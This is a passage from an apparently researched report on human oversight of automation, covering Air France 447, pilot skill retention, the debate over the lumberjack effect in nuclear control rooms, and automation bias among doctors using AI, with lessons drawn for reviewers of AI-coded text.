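When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was descending at 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up and an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The stall warning then stopped, although the stall continued, because the warning depended on angle-of-attack readings that the computers rejected whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice, he seems to have responded by wrongly pulling the nose up again, which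 silenced the warning.

Nobody in the cockpit identified the stall. In the terms of the previous section, the pilots could perceive that they were losing height but did not comprehend why. The recordings end at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

### Automation, displays, training and startle

BEA's account of the automation focuses on what the crew could learn from it in the time they had, and does not conclude that the autopilot had made these pilots forget how to fly. The computers had detected that the airspeeds were inconsistent, but the crew were notified only that the autopilot and thrust control were off and that the control mode had changed. No message named the airspeed readings as the cause. A coding tool that calculates a low confidence for a code but displays an ordinary ticked box has the same defect, although its reviewer has much longer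 than a minute to investigate.

The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show how to move the controls to follow a chosen path, may also have misled the pilot flying. The bars vanished when the autopilot disconnected. They later reappeared automatically, with a target climb of 1,400 feet a minute, four seconds before the long stall warning began. The investigators think the pilot probably tried to follow them, which would be a case of automation bias. But the recorder did not store the position of the bars, so this part of the explanation is based on simulation and inference.

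Other displays made the stall hard to recognise. The crew had no direct reading of the angle of attack, and they had no visual sign specific to a stall once the computers could no longer calculate the minimum speed. They had to recognise it from a warning sound and from buffet, the shaking that comes with a stall. Another alarm had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning started. The central display gave a maximum speed but no minimum, and the pilot flying may have thought they were going too fast. At one point he said, "I have the impression we have speed," and moved the thrust levers to idle.

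Neither copilot had trained at high altitude in hand flying or in using the unreliable-airspeed procedure. They had practised stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, knowing that the warning was coming. They had also practised losing their airspeed readings a few months before the accident, but in that exercise the displays only disagreed, without the many messages they saw over the Atlantic. The autopilot normally flies the cruise, so they did not get the missing practice on ordinary flights either.

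This makes the accident weak evidence for deskilling, because a pilot cannot lose a skill he never acquired. It is better evidence for Bainbridge's point about operators who never did the job by hand. An internal Air France safety review gives some support for actual loss of skill. It found that some long-haul pilots handled aircraft poorly and noted a loss of general aeronautical knowledge, but it covered the airline's pilots in general and does not establish what had happened to these two.

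The investigators found it fairly easy to understand why a startled pilot would pull too hard on the stick in the first few seconds, but not why he kept doing so. They could not determine the reason, but suggest that he may have been concentrating on the roll, that he may have wanted to climb even before the autopilot disconnected, or that he may have had no attention left for the flight path.

Other crews had reacted similarly to parts of the same problem. BEA studied earlier cases of lost airspeed readings in cruise and found that pilots had never applied the emergency manoeuvre, and that almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. In the cases the airline and manufacturer knew about, however, the aircraft had not strayed far from its path. Failing to recognise the problem was therefore common and usually survivable, but the pilot of flight 447 also pulled the nose up and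 held it there.

Courts have disagreed about how much responsibility Air France and Airbus bear for the crash. In 2023, a lower court cleared both companies because it found some imprudence but no certain causal link to the crash (*Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, Claims Journal, 2026). On 21 May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted both of manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Air France was accused of failing to train crews for iced probes, and Airbus of failing to warn airlines urgently enough or ensure that they provided the training (Newsday, 2026). Both companies said they would appeal.

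### Which skills survive

To find out how prolonged use of automation affects pilots beyond a single accident, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a full simulator at NASA. The seven captains and nine first officers had an average of 17,844 flying hours, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg by itself.

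Each pilot flew for about five hours in two sessions. A 747 pilot working for the experimenters acted as copilot, carrying out routine tasks on request but offering no advice. The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches, in which a pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. In the tests of hand-flying skill, they flew a programmed route with the autopilot on, by hand while following the flight director, or by hand using only the basic instruments.

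All 16 pilots had received considerable training in flying from basic instruments, but only two still practised it even occasionally. They still flew well. On the arrival, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds by more than ten knots when flying from basic instruments, compared with 8% on autopilot. They left the assigned course once in 48 opportunities. Neither the type of automation nor recent practice made a significant difference on the arrival or the approach.

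The exception was the missed approach, where pilots who flew by hand with the flight director and automatic thrust missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds, while those who did everything themselves missed only two. A similar but weaker pattern on the arrival led Casner and colleagues to suspect that automatic thrust causes trouble when pilots use it without the autopilot, or that pilots do not fully understand it in that role.

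The pilots did much worse on cognitive tasks. In another set of flights, the experimenters had them navigate by radio beacon, without the flight management computer. All of them had trained with beacons, but none still practised using them without the computer's route for reference.

| Task without the flight management computer | Errors |
|---|---|
| Keep within 10 knots of the assigned speed | 0 of 32 |
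| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keep within 300 feet of the assigned altitude | 5 of 32 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude on the approach | 3 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after breaking off the landing | 6 of 16 |
| Identify the point for breaking off the landing | 7 of 16 |

Only one pilot made none of these errors. The errors came when pilots had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. Four pilots read out an altitude from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Almost all the pilots could still work the beacon equipment, so forgetting how to use it does not explain the results. In the same flights, no pilot strayed more than ten knots from an assigned speed, so the navigation errors are hard to attribute to general clumsiness or a bad day.

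The pilots also had to deal with three instrument failures after the experimenters had secretly disabled the system that normally announces them. All 16 pilots commented when an altimeter began to lag, but five did not check it against the other altimeters. All five went on to leave their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who checked.

The third failure resembled the one on flight 447, with every airspeed indicator showing the same wrong speed. All but one pilot followed the false reading until the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column as a stall approaches, went off. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first vibration, as the crew of flight 447 needed to do. Eight pilots resolved the problem after at most two activations, but the other eight had between four and 13. All but one pilot eventually diagnosed the fault. The pilots knew they were in a simulator and felt the control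 column shake, so their better reactions do not show that they would have saved flight 447.

### What pilots thought about

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilot whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more broadly (such as planning ahead), or something unrelated. Pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 7% when they flew from basic instruments. Their thoughts were unrelated 20% of the time with the flight management computer and 5% without it.

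Casner and colleagues found no significant relationship between wandering thoughts and errors in handling the aircraft. But pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so differences in mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in these errors. Unrelated thoughts also correlated with the number of stick-shaker activations in the airspeed failure, at 0.76. They suggest that some pilots use the time that automation frees to follow the flight, which keeps their navigation and diagnosis in practice, while others think about something else and gradually lose these skills.

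This is plausible, but the study cannot establish it. The experimenters did not test the pilots before they began using automation, so they could not measure anyone's loss of skill directly. They also asked about the pilots' thoughts during one day in a simulator, not over years of work. A distractible person might both daydream more and navigate worse, regardless of how automation had affected their skills. With only 16 pilots, the true correlations could be considerably weaker or stronger than the measured ones.

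Casner and colleagues recount that in 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand skills had held up surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and other thinking skills had deteriorated significantly. The 747 study found a similar difference between the two kinds of skill among pilots who were still flying for a living.

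The two kinds of skill therefore need different practice. A pilot who has thoroughly learned to scan the instruments and move the controls can do so with little deliberate thought, and needs only occasional practice to keep the skill. To navigate, a pilot has to form a new mental picture on every flight. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science, calling this "flat-out intellectual work". A pilot can fly by hand every week without doing this work if a computer tracks the plane's position and a pair of bars shows where to steer.

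Coding text involves almost no hand skill, so nearly everything a reviewer could lose is thinking skill, which is where the pilots did badly. Some kinds of practice would not prevent that loss. A researcher who codes some comments herself, but from a list of themes that an AI drafted, is like a pilot following the flight director with the autopilot off. She practises applying themes but not working out which themes the comments need. To maintain that second skill, she would have to start from uncoded comments now and then and build a list herself.

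### What regulators ask for, and whether it works

After the accident, BEA recommended that Europe's aviation safety regulator require regular exercises in manually handling an approaching stall and recovering from a stall, including at high altitude. It also asked for training in every backup control mode. Newsday notes that the crash led to changes in pilot training.

The main US guidance is *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists as active. It recommends practices for airlines, charter operators and training centres on flying by hand, managing automated systems, monitoring, and controlling the aircraft's speed and height together. Werfelman's *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (2022) reported that the FAA had drafted the circular because of persistent weaknesses in how crews manage automation. The draft encouraged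 operators to give pilots more chances to fly by hand on ordinary passenger flights, but AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots* pointed out that it was guidance rather than a set of fixed requirements.

Mohan Ranganathan, a safety consultant and former Boeing instructor, was still making this complaint in October 2026, in The New Indian Express' *'Automation is eroding pilots' manual flying skills'*. His experience makes his opinion useful, but it does not measure whether pilots have got worse since 2022 or whether the extra practice has helped.

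The 747 study only modestly supports more hand flying. Casner and colleagues recommended additional practice flying from the basic instruments, and thought that following the flight director by hand probably did too little to keep instrument scanning sharp. Yet recent practice did not predict how well their pilots flew the arrival or approach. Only two of the pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and flight director off, so the study had little chance of detecting a benefit. It does suggest that more hand flying alone would not address the larger problem, because the pilots' hand-flying skills were already fairly good.

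Practice in diagnosing familiar faults also may not carry over to new ones. Seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, and these seven did no better than the others on any of the three failures. The paper suggests that such training may cover only a few familiar faults. BEA similarly criticized Air France's simulator sessions, where crews followed a known scenario and never experienced the surprise of a real failure. A reviewer who trains on the same dozen miscoded comments every year might likewise learn to find those dozen without getting better at finding other errors.

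Casner and colleagues also considered asking pilots to monitor more actively. Standard procedures already call for this. For example, when the flight management computer calculates where to begin the descent, the crew should make a rough calculation of their own. Barshi recommends that supervisors keep up what he calls "proper paranoia", an expectation that even very reliable automation may do something unexpected at any minute. That attitude is hard to maintain through thousands of uneventful hours, and Casner and colleagues were unsure whether people can get better at maintaining it at all. They were more hopeful about frequent practice in navigation and diagnosis, and cited evidence that pilots could do some of it on computer-based simulators. The equivalent for a team coding text is much easier to arrange, since it needs only a set of unread comments and some time.

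## Nuclear control rooms and the cost of more automation

Human factors researchers expect people with a more highly automated system to perform better and find the work easier while it functions, but to do worse when it fails and they have to take over, partly because they have lost situation awareness. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

A department might have to choose between software that groups similar comments and software that also assigns the themes. If the out-of-the-loop effect is real, the second tool will save more time but leave its reviewers less able to handle its mistakes. The evidence for the effect comes mostly from students doing simplified tasks, and the main challenge to it comes from research on licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator.

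### Eighteen experiments

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. To rank the degrees, they divided a task into four stages. In a hospital, a machine might highlight abnormal symptoms (acquiring information), combine them into a diagnosis (analysing information), recommend a treatment (choosing an action) and run the pump that delivers the drug (carrying out the action). Each stage also has levels, so a program that picks one treatment is more automated than one that offers the doctor several.

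A system counted as more automated if it worked at a higher level within a stage, reached a later stage, or did both. This rule cannot rank a system that does a lot at an early stage against one that does a little at a late stage, but none of the 18 experiments included that comparison.

The original papers rarely gave effect sizes, so the team could not average them as a meta-analysis normally would. Instead, they ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, treating two conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high automation, and people do significantly better with high automation than with the other two, which are tied. Two of the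 three pairs are in the expected order, and after a correction for the tie,

tau = 2 / √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82

The team averaged these values across experiments.

| As the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

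All four averages are in the predicted direction, although the one for workload narrowly missed statistical significance. They measure how consistently the results followed the prediction, not how large the effects were. In an experiment with two conditions, any significant drop in performance gives a tau of −1, whether people were a second slower or lost control of the simulated plant. So nobody can use the −0.34 to estimate how many more errors a reviewer would miss with a more automated tool.

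The harm from more automation was most consistent when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that tested this change, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing an action helps people to understand the situation, much as producing words helps people to remember them. They advise keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if those people may have to take over. They doubt that a medium degree of automation avoids the harm altogether, although Endsley and Kiris's navigation study had seemed to suggest that it could.

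The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Manzey and Onnasch co-authored both. The team also looked for the boundary after seeing the overall results. Two experiments from one research group cannot establish the boundary as a general rule, though it is a sensible place to expect trouble.

The boundary is also hard to find in text analysis. Software that collects every comment about a clinic is acquiring information, and software that groups similar comments is analysing it. When Consult ticks a theme for a comment, it makes a choice for the reviewer, which puts it on the more harmful side of the boundary. But choosing a theme also involves interpreting what the writer meant, which is a form of analysis. Interpretation is most of the job when coding comments, so a team that automates it leaves less for people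 to do than a hospital that automates diagnosis but leaves treatment to a doctor.

### From students to licensed operators

Students took part in all but four of the 18 experiments. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, examined those four separately in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. One tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise, and another gave military personnel a futuristic task that only partly matched their expertise. The other two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots on tasks closer to their own work. Of the four, only the experiment with controllers measured performance after the automation failed. The controllers did significantly better with a reliable aid than without one. When the aid failed, they tended to do worse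 than when working by hand, but not significantly so. The statistically significant evidence that more automation worsens performance after a failure therefore came entirely from students.

Jamieson and Skraaning had data from two older experiments that could help fill this gap. Both used full-scope simulators, which reproduce a nuclear plant and its control room. They varied the automation of operating procedures, the step-by-step instructions operators follow to test equipment or deal with a fault. A computerised procedure system can display the steps, check whether the plant is ready for the next one, and carry some of them out.

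*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes the first experiment, which took place in 2002 at a simulator owned by the French electricity company EDF. Routine work was more efficient with automated procedures, as the lumberjack effect predicts. The degree of automation made no significant difference to situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure. But the reported statistics are consistent with a sample of only six participants, who worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. The slides describe them as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another, so this experiment provides little evidence about experts.

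The second experiment, also from 2002, was a better test. Eight crews of three licensed operators worked in the Halden project's simulator in Norway under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation of the procedures. Each crew completed four variants of a scenario, which the experimenters randomly assigned to the conditions.

Every variant had three phases. The crew first spent about half an hour on a periodic test of the pressure relief system, opening and closing 16 pilot valves and checking that each relief valve closed. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The crew could solve the problem by closing a separate block valve. In the second phase, the experimenters introduced a disturbance, such as a leak in the turbine hall or the failure of a cooling pump, in which the pressure relief system helped keep the plant safe. The crew then had to close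 the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant. In the third phase, the reactor shut down automatically, which opened the faulty relief valve again.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, found neither the expected fall in workload nor the expected decline in performance after the failure. Situation awareness rose with more automation, though it was expected to fall. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

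### Whether the automation failed

The meta-analysis team (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues) replied in the same journal with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). They objected that the valve had failed but the procedure system had not. A proper test would have required the system to stop working, suggest a wrong step or leave out a critical warning. A working system that helps operators manage faults might well make them better at managing a stuck valve.

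Jamieson and Skraaning reasonably answered that the procedure system could not move to its next step while the valve was stuck open, because the plant did not meet the conditions for that step. The automation had stopped being useful to the crew. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argue that researchers have defined failure either too narrowly or too broadly, and use three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow definition. Endsley, who rejects most of their other arguments, agrees with them here, because many real automation failures begin in the equipment that the automation depends on.

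On flight 447, for example, the trouble began when the probes iced over. If only a breakdown in the automation itself counts as a failure, the autopilot did not fail, and one of the best-known accidents involving automation would be irrelevant to the lumberjack effect.

Still, the objection identifies a limit of the Halden experiment, which tested only automation that stops. A stop gives the crew a reason to look for the problem, whereas a confident recommendation of the wrong step discourages them from looking. Wrong codes are usually more like the wrong recommendation, because a language model that misreads a comment still assigns it a code. The Halden result is more relevant to a tool that leaves a comment uncoded and flags it for review.

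In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke would go further and place failures within a whole system of people and machines. A consultation can go wrong even when the model works correctly, for example because someone scanned the letters badly or the approved list lacks a theme. A reviewer who checks only whether the model applied the list correctly will miss both problems.

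### What the crews knew and what they felt

The finding on situation awareness depends on an unusual questionnaire. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight process parameters had been, and the researchers compared their answers with those of experts on the plant. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. Endsley added that by the end of a scenario, the crew might have worked out things they had not understood when the valve stuck.

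Jamieson and Skraaning replied that no measure of situation awareness is well enough validated for process control, and that the operators were recalling a fault they had dealt with repeatedly. The first point is fair but does not make their questionnaire a measure of the plant's current state. In the clinic consultation, the equivalent would be asking a reviewer which themes matter most to the health authority, which she could answer perfectly without knowing which comments the AI had miscoded. The questionnaire result is therefore poor evidence that automation improved the crews' awareness during the failure. The findings on response time and task performance do not depend on the questionnaire, and they also showed no harm from more automation.

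With more automation, the operators themselves rated their cooperation with the system as worse and reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty. Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the lumberjack effect concerns performance, and that operators might simply have disliked a new system or been unfamiliar with it.

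Both readings are possible. Experienced operators may notice that they are losing track of a procedure and work harder to compensate, so their performance doesn't drop until they can't work any harder. If so, the ratings would be an early warning, but they are not evidence that the crews handled the valve worse. Similarly, a team evaluating a coding tool should collect reviewers' complaints but not treat them as an error rate.

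### Eight crews

An experiment with only eight crews can easily miss a real difference. Wickens and colleagues said that researchers who claim to have found no effect should show that they could have detected one. Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) with a larger analysis that included two more scenarios from the same series of experiments. Automation again had no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They calculated that this analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect (its statistical power).

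This makes a large effect unlikely in that simulator. But power is lower for smaller effects, which could still matter in a nuclear plant. Small samples also weaken the expert studies that Jamieson and Skraaning cite in support. One had six participants and another had three in each condition. Endsley notes that performance in both studies was worse with high automation, though not significantly.

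Wickens and colleagues also objected that the Halden experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the whole trade-off. That is true, but it left out only the benefit of automation, which few people dispute. An experiment can show whether failures do more harm under heavier automation without measuring how much time the automation saves on an ordinary day.

### Expertise, teamwork and procedures

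Even if more automation really had no drawbacks for the crews, the experiment does not show why. Jamieson and Skraaning emphasise that the operators were professionals doing realistic work. Their expertise must have helped, since a student would not know what a block valve was for. But expertise does not generally protect people from the drawbacks of automation. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts, and the highly experienced Boeing 747 pilots still made basic navigation errors.

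The crews also had three people in the control room, so one could follow the procedure while another watched the plant. The French participants had no such help and showed no significant harm from more automation either. This is slight evidence against teamwork as the explanation, but there were only about six of those participants, so any harm could easily have gone unnoticed.

Endsley suggests that the task made it easier for the crews to stay in the loop. Working through a checklist is less likely to put people out of the loop than continuously steering something, especially if nothing else competes for their attention, and after the first stuck valve the crews would have been expecting another. Jamieson and Skraaning strongly dispute this description. Their crews had to watch for other deviations and diagnose several problems in parallel, and some never found the block valve solution,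 even though the fault recurred.

No one has properly tested any of these explanations separately. That would require an experiment in which, for example, the same operators faced the same fault alone and in crews, at both low and high degrees of automation. Endsley instead cites a collection of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, and attributes 58% of them to poor situation awareness or being out of the loop. The collection confirms that these problems affect professionals outside the laboratory, but it cannot show that more automation makes them more frequent, because it omits flights on which crews successfully handled a failure.

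In another study of complex control work, *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. found that people reported less workload as automation increased, during both normal and disrupted operations, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. The fall in workload fits the lumberjack effect and differs from the Halden result. This consistency in performance is encouraging for supporters of automation, although a disruption in the work is not necessarily a failure of the automation.

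### Whether automation comes in degrees

More fundamentally, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can reliably say how automated a complex job is. In a 1998 experiment at Halden, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification from records of what the plant's automatic devices had done. They counted how many devices were active, added up how long each had run, and subtracted the work operators had done by hand. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any ranking of the scenarios, and no formula reproduced the experts' original ranking.

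Airlines had a similar experience. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a US working group which found that several operators dropped their initial rigid definitions of automation levels because pilots combine the autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust in ways that do not fit a single scale.

Coding software is also hard to rank by how automated it is. One tool might draft the themes and leave people to apply them, while another applies themes that people wrote. The first automates the more creative part of the work, and the second automates most of the reading. A buyer would learn more by asking what the reviewer still has to read and decide than by asking which tool is more automated.

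### What carries over to text

Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that researchers have found no reliable pattern of harm from more automation in realistic complex work. Endsley replies that the lumberjack effect only makes failures more probable, so a few null results cannot refute it. Endsley's logic is right, but a designer also needs to know how much more probable failures become. The student experiments are a good reason to look for the harm in a new setting, but they cannot show how large it will be for experts.

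The Halden experiment has the opposite limitation. It tested people who already knew the job on an unfamiliar system over a few scenarios, so it could not detect the slow loss of thinking skills that Casner and colleagues suspected in pilots. A crew that had relied on automated procedures for ten years might respond quite differently to a stuck valve.

Reviewers of AI-coded text resemble the nuclear operators in their expertise and in the complexity of what they handle, but most lack the operators' other advantages. They often work alone, and they have no procedure for deciding which comments to distrust. A crew that missed the stuck valve at first could still notice it as the temperature fell and the plant lost coolant, but a miscoded comment has no continuing effects to alert a reviewer who missed it.

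## Doctors who read images and heart sounds with AI

Doctors who read scans with AI do much the same job as reviewers of AI-coded comments. In both jobs, the software proposes an answer and an expert accepts or changes it. But in medicine, a biopsy or a few years of follow-up can often show who was right, so researchers can count the expert's mistakes rather than only her disagreements with the software.

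Researchers have looked for both automation bias, where a doctor follows wrong advice from the AI, and deskilling, where months of working with AI make a doctor worse at the job without it. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can detect only automation bias. To detect deskilling, researchers have to measure how well doctors work without AI before they start using it and again after months of use.

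### Wrong ratings on mammograms

In a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 50 mammograms to 27 radiologists. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what the patient needs next. They also saw a category suggested by what they believed was a new AI system, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

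| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, correctly rated only five or six of the 12 cases in which the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists correctly rated two or three. When the suggestion was right, all three experience groups scored almost the same, so a hospital that tested its staff only on such cases would hardly be able to tell novices from veterans.

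Everyone saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the gap between the two columns includes both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine, but warns against applying its figures directly to practice because the system was simulated.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided. Six weeks later they read the same cases with commercial software that marked suspicious regions. The software missed 14 of the cancers. On these cases, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the software and 39% with it.

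The readers coped better with false alarms. In another 14 cases, the software marked a region although the patient had no cancer. Readers cleared 21% of these cases on their own and 39% with the software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone. Only two did so when the software displayed three marks, perhaps because the low suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100 reassured them.

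The harm therefore came from what the software left unmarked, much like the unticked box in Consult. Eye tracking showed that readers made slightly fewer fixations on the cancers the software missed, 0.44 a second compared with 0.47 without AI. This fall of about 6% is far smaller than the fall in sensitivity, so the readers probably also interpreted what they saw differently.

The researchers advise software companies to focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms. They also advise against adding more marks to the screen to do this, since readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. A coding tool that ticks every plausible theme would face the same trade-off between missed themes and review time.

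These percentages are not estimates for ordinary screening. Two-thirds of the test cases had cancer, and the software was wrong on nearly half of them because the researchers had chosen cases on which it failed. How often doctors follow bad advice also varies a good deal. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases.

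The mammogram readers failed to recognise bad AI advice, but doctors can also fail to recognise good advice. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested five cardiologists on 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. Their misdiagnosis rate for the severe condition was 20.6% when they worked alone, and it improved only slightly with an AI that correctly flagged every severe case. AI support can still help, and RSNA (2025) reported another eye-tracking study in which it improved radiologists' detection of breast cancer. The benefit depends on doctors recognising when the advice is good, which some of the cardiologists failed to do.

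### Heart sounds and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI works well at first and then deteriorates. The 48 participants included 18 final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, with two visual displays of each, and classified them as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing, but they had edited its recommendations so that it became less reliable after every tenth recording.

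| Recordings | AI correct | False alarms by the AI | Abnormal sounds the AI missed | Participants correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 1 | 0 | 81.5% |
| 11–20 | 60% | 3 | 1 | Above 60%, but below unaided level |
| 21–30 | 50% | 3 | 2 | Above 50%, but below unaided level |
| 31–40 | 0% | 5 | 5 | 58.3% |

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened and answered, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Their first answers measured performance without the AI, which did not change significantly over the four blocks. The recordings had evidently not become harder, so the decline came from the AI.

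In the first block, participants working with the AI did worse than the AI would have done alone, because they sometimes overruled it when it was right. In later blocks, they did better than the AI would have done alone but worse than they would have done without it, because they corrected some of its mistakes and accepted others.

In the last block, the AI contradicted every right answer and agreed with every wrong one. A participant who noticed this could have scored 100% by always choosing the opposite. The researchers had also paired each sound with the display from a different recording, which gave participants another clue. Most participants still seem not to have realised that anything was wrong. When the researchers asked afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said they had noticed it when asked directly about changes in the system.

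Participants' trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Their confidence in their own classifications fell by about as much, from 3.39 to 3.04, and began to fall sooner. People who answered first also lost confidence in their unaided answers, although those answers were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who disagreed with a system they believed to be 96% accurate doubted themselves instead of the system. This is relevant to Bainbridge's question of why an operator's judgement should prevail over the computer's.

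The experiment was limited in that participants heard isolated recordings and had no patient to examine. The AI deteriorated quickly and always in the same order, whereas a real fault might come and go. The researchers also cannot separate the effect of the AI's errors in the last block from the effect of the mismatched displays. But a slower decline would probably be harder to notice, and doctors in a clinic would face fatigue and other demands on their attention.

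### Answering before seeing the AI

Cognitive forcing means making people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, used the term more broadly, for designs that interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's advice. They argued that people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead form and apply a general rule about when to follow the AI. An explanation beside the recommendation doesn't help much if people don't think about it.

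Researchers tested three "cognitive forcing" designs: one required participants to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, another delayed the recommendation, and the third showed it only on request. The participants were about 200 workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. They accepted wrong recommendations significantly less often with these designs than with simple explanations. However, there was a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

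Schlicker and colleagues expected their participants to benefit too from answering before they saw the AI's answer. But in the last block, those who answered first got 52.1% right, while those who saw the AI's answer first got 64.6%. The two groups did not differ significantly over the whole experiment.

This is good evidence that answering first does not reliably protect medically trained people from a failing AI, but much weaker evidence that it does harm. The reversal appeared in only one block of ten recordings, in which the AI was always wrong and the displays did not match the sounds. Each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied widely.

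The result does not contradict the 2021 experiment either. Buçinca and colleagues compared cognitive forcing with explanations, which the heart-sound experiment did not test. The 2021 participants were laypeople, and only one of the three designs made them answer first. Schlicker and colleagues measured accuracy during an unannounced decline, which is a harder test than resisting an occasional wrong suggestion. Together, the two experiments suggest that cognitive forcing helps people think about a case but may not help them stick to their conclusion.

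In the heart-sound study, people's first answers were good, but revising them made them worse. One possible reason is that a doctor who has just committed to an answer takes the AI's disagreement as a correction. After several of these, she may conclude that she is bad at heart sounds. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first has not written down her own, so she has less to retract. Schlicker and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit the fall in confidence.

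Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's, which he calls the easiest protection against anchoring. He also recommends writing a line about every disagreement, so that after a year the department has a record of where the tool fails. Given the heart-sound result, the second habit seems more promising, because a written first answer stays on record even if the doctor changes her mind. In those later blocks, a hospital that kept the first answers would have had better diagnoses than one that kept only the final ones.

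### Why feedback may not be enough

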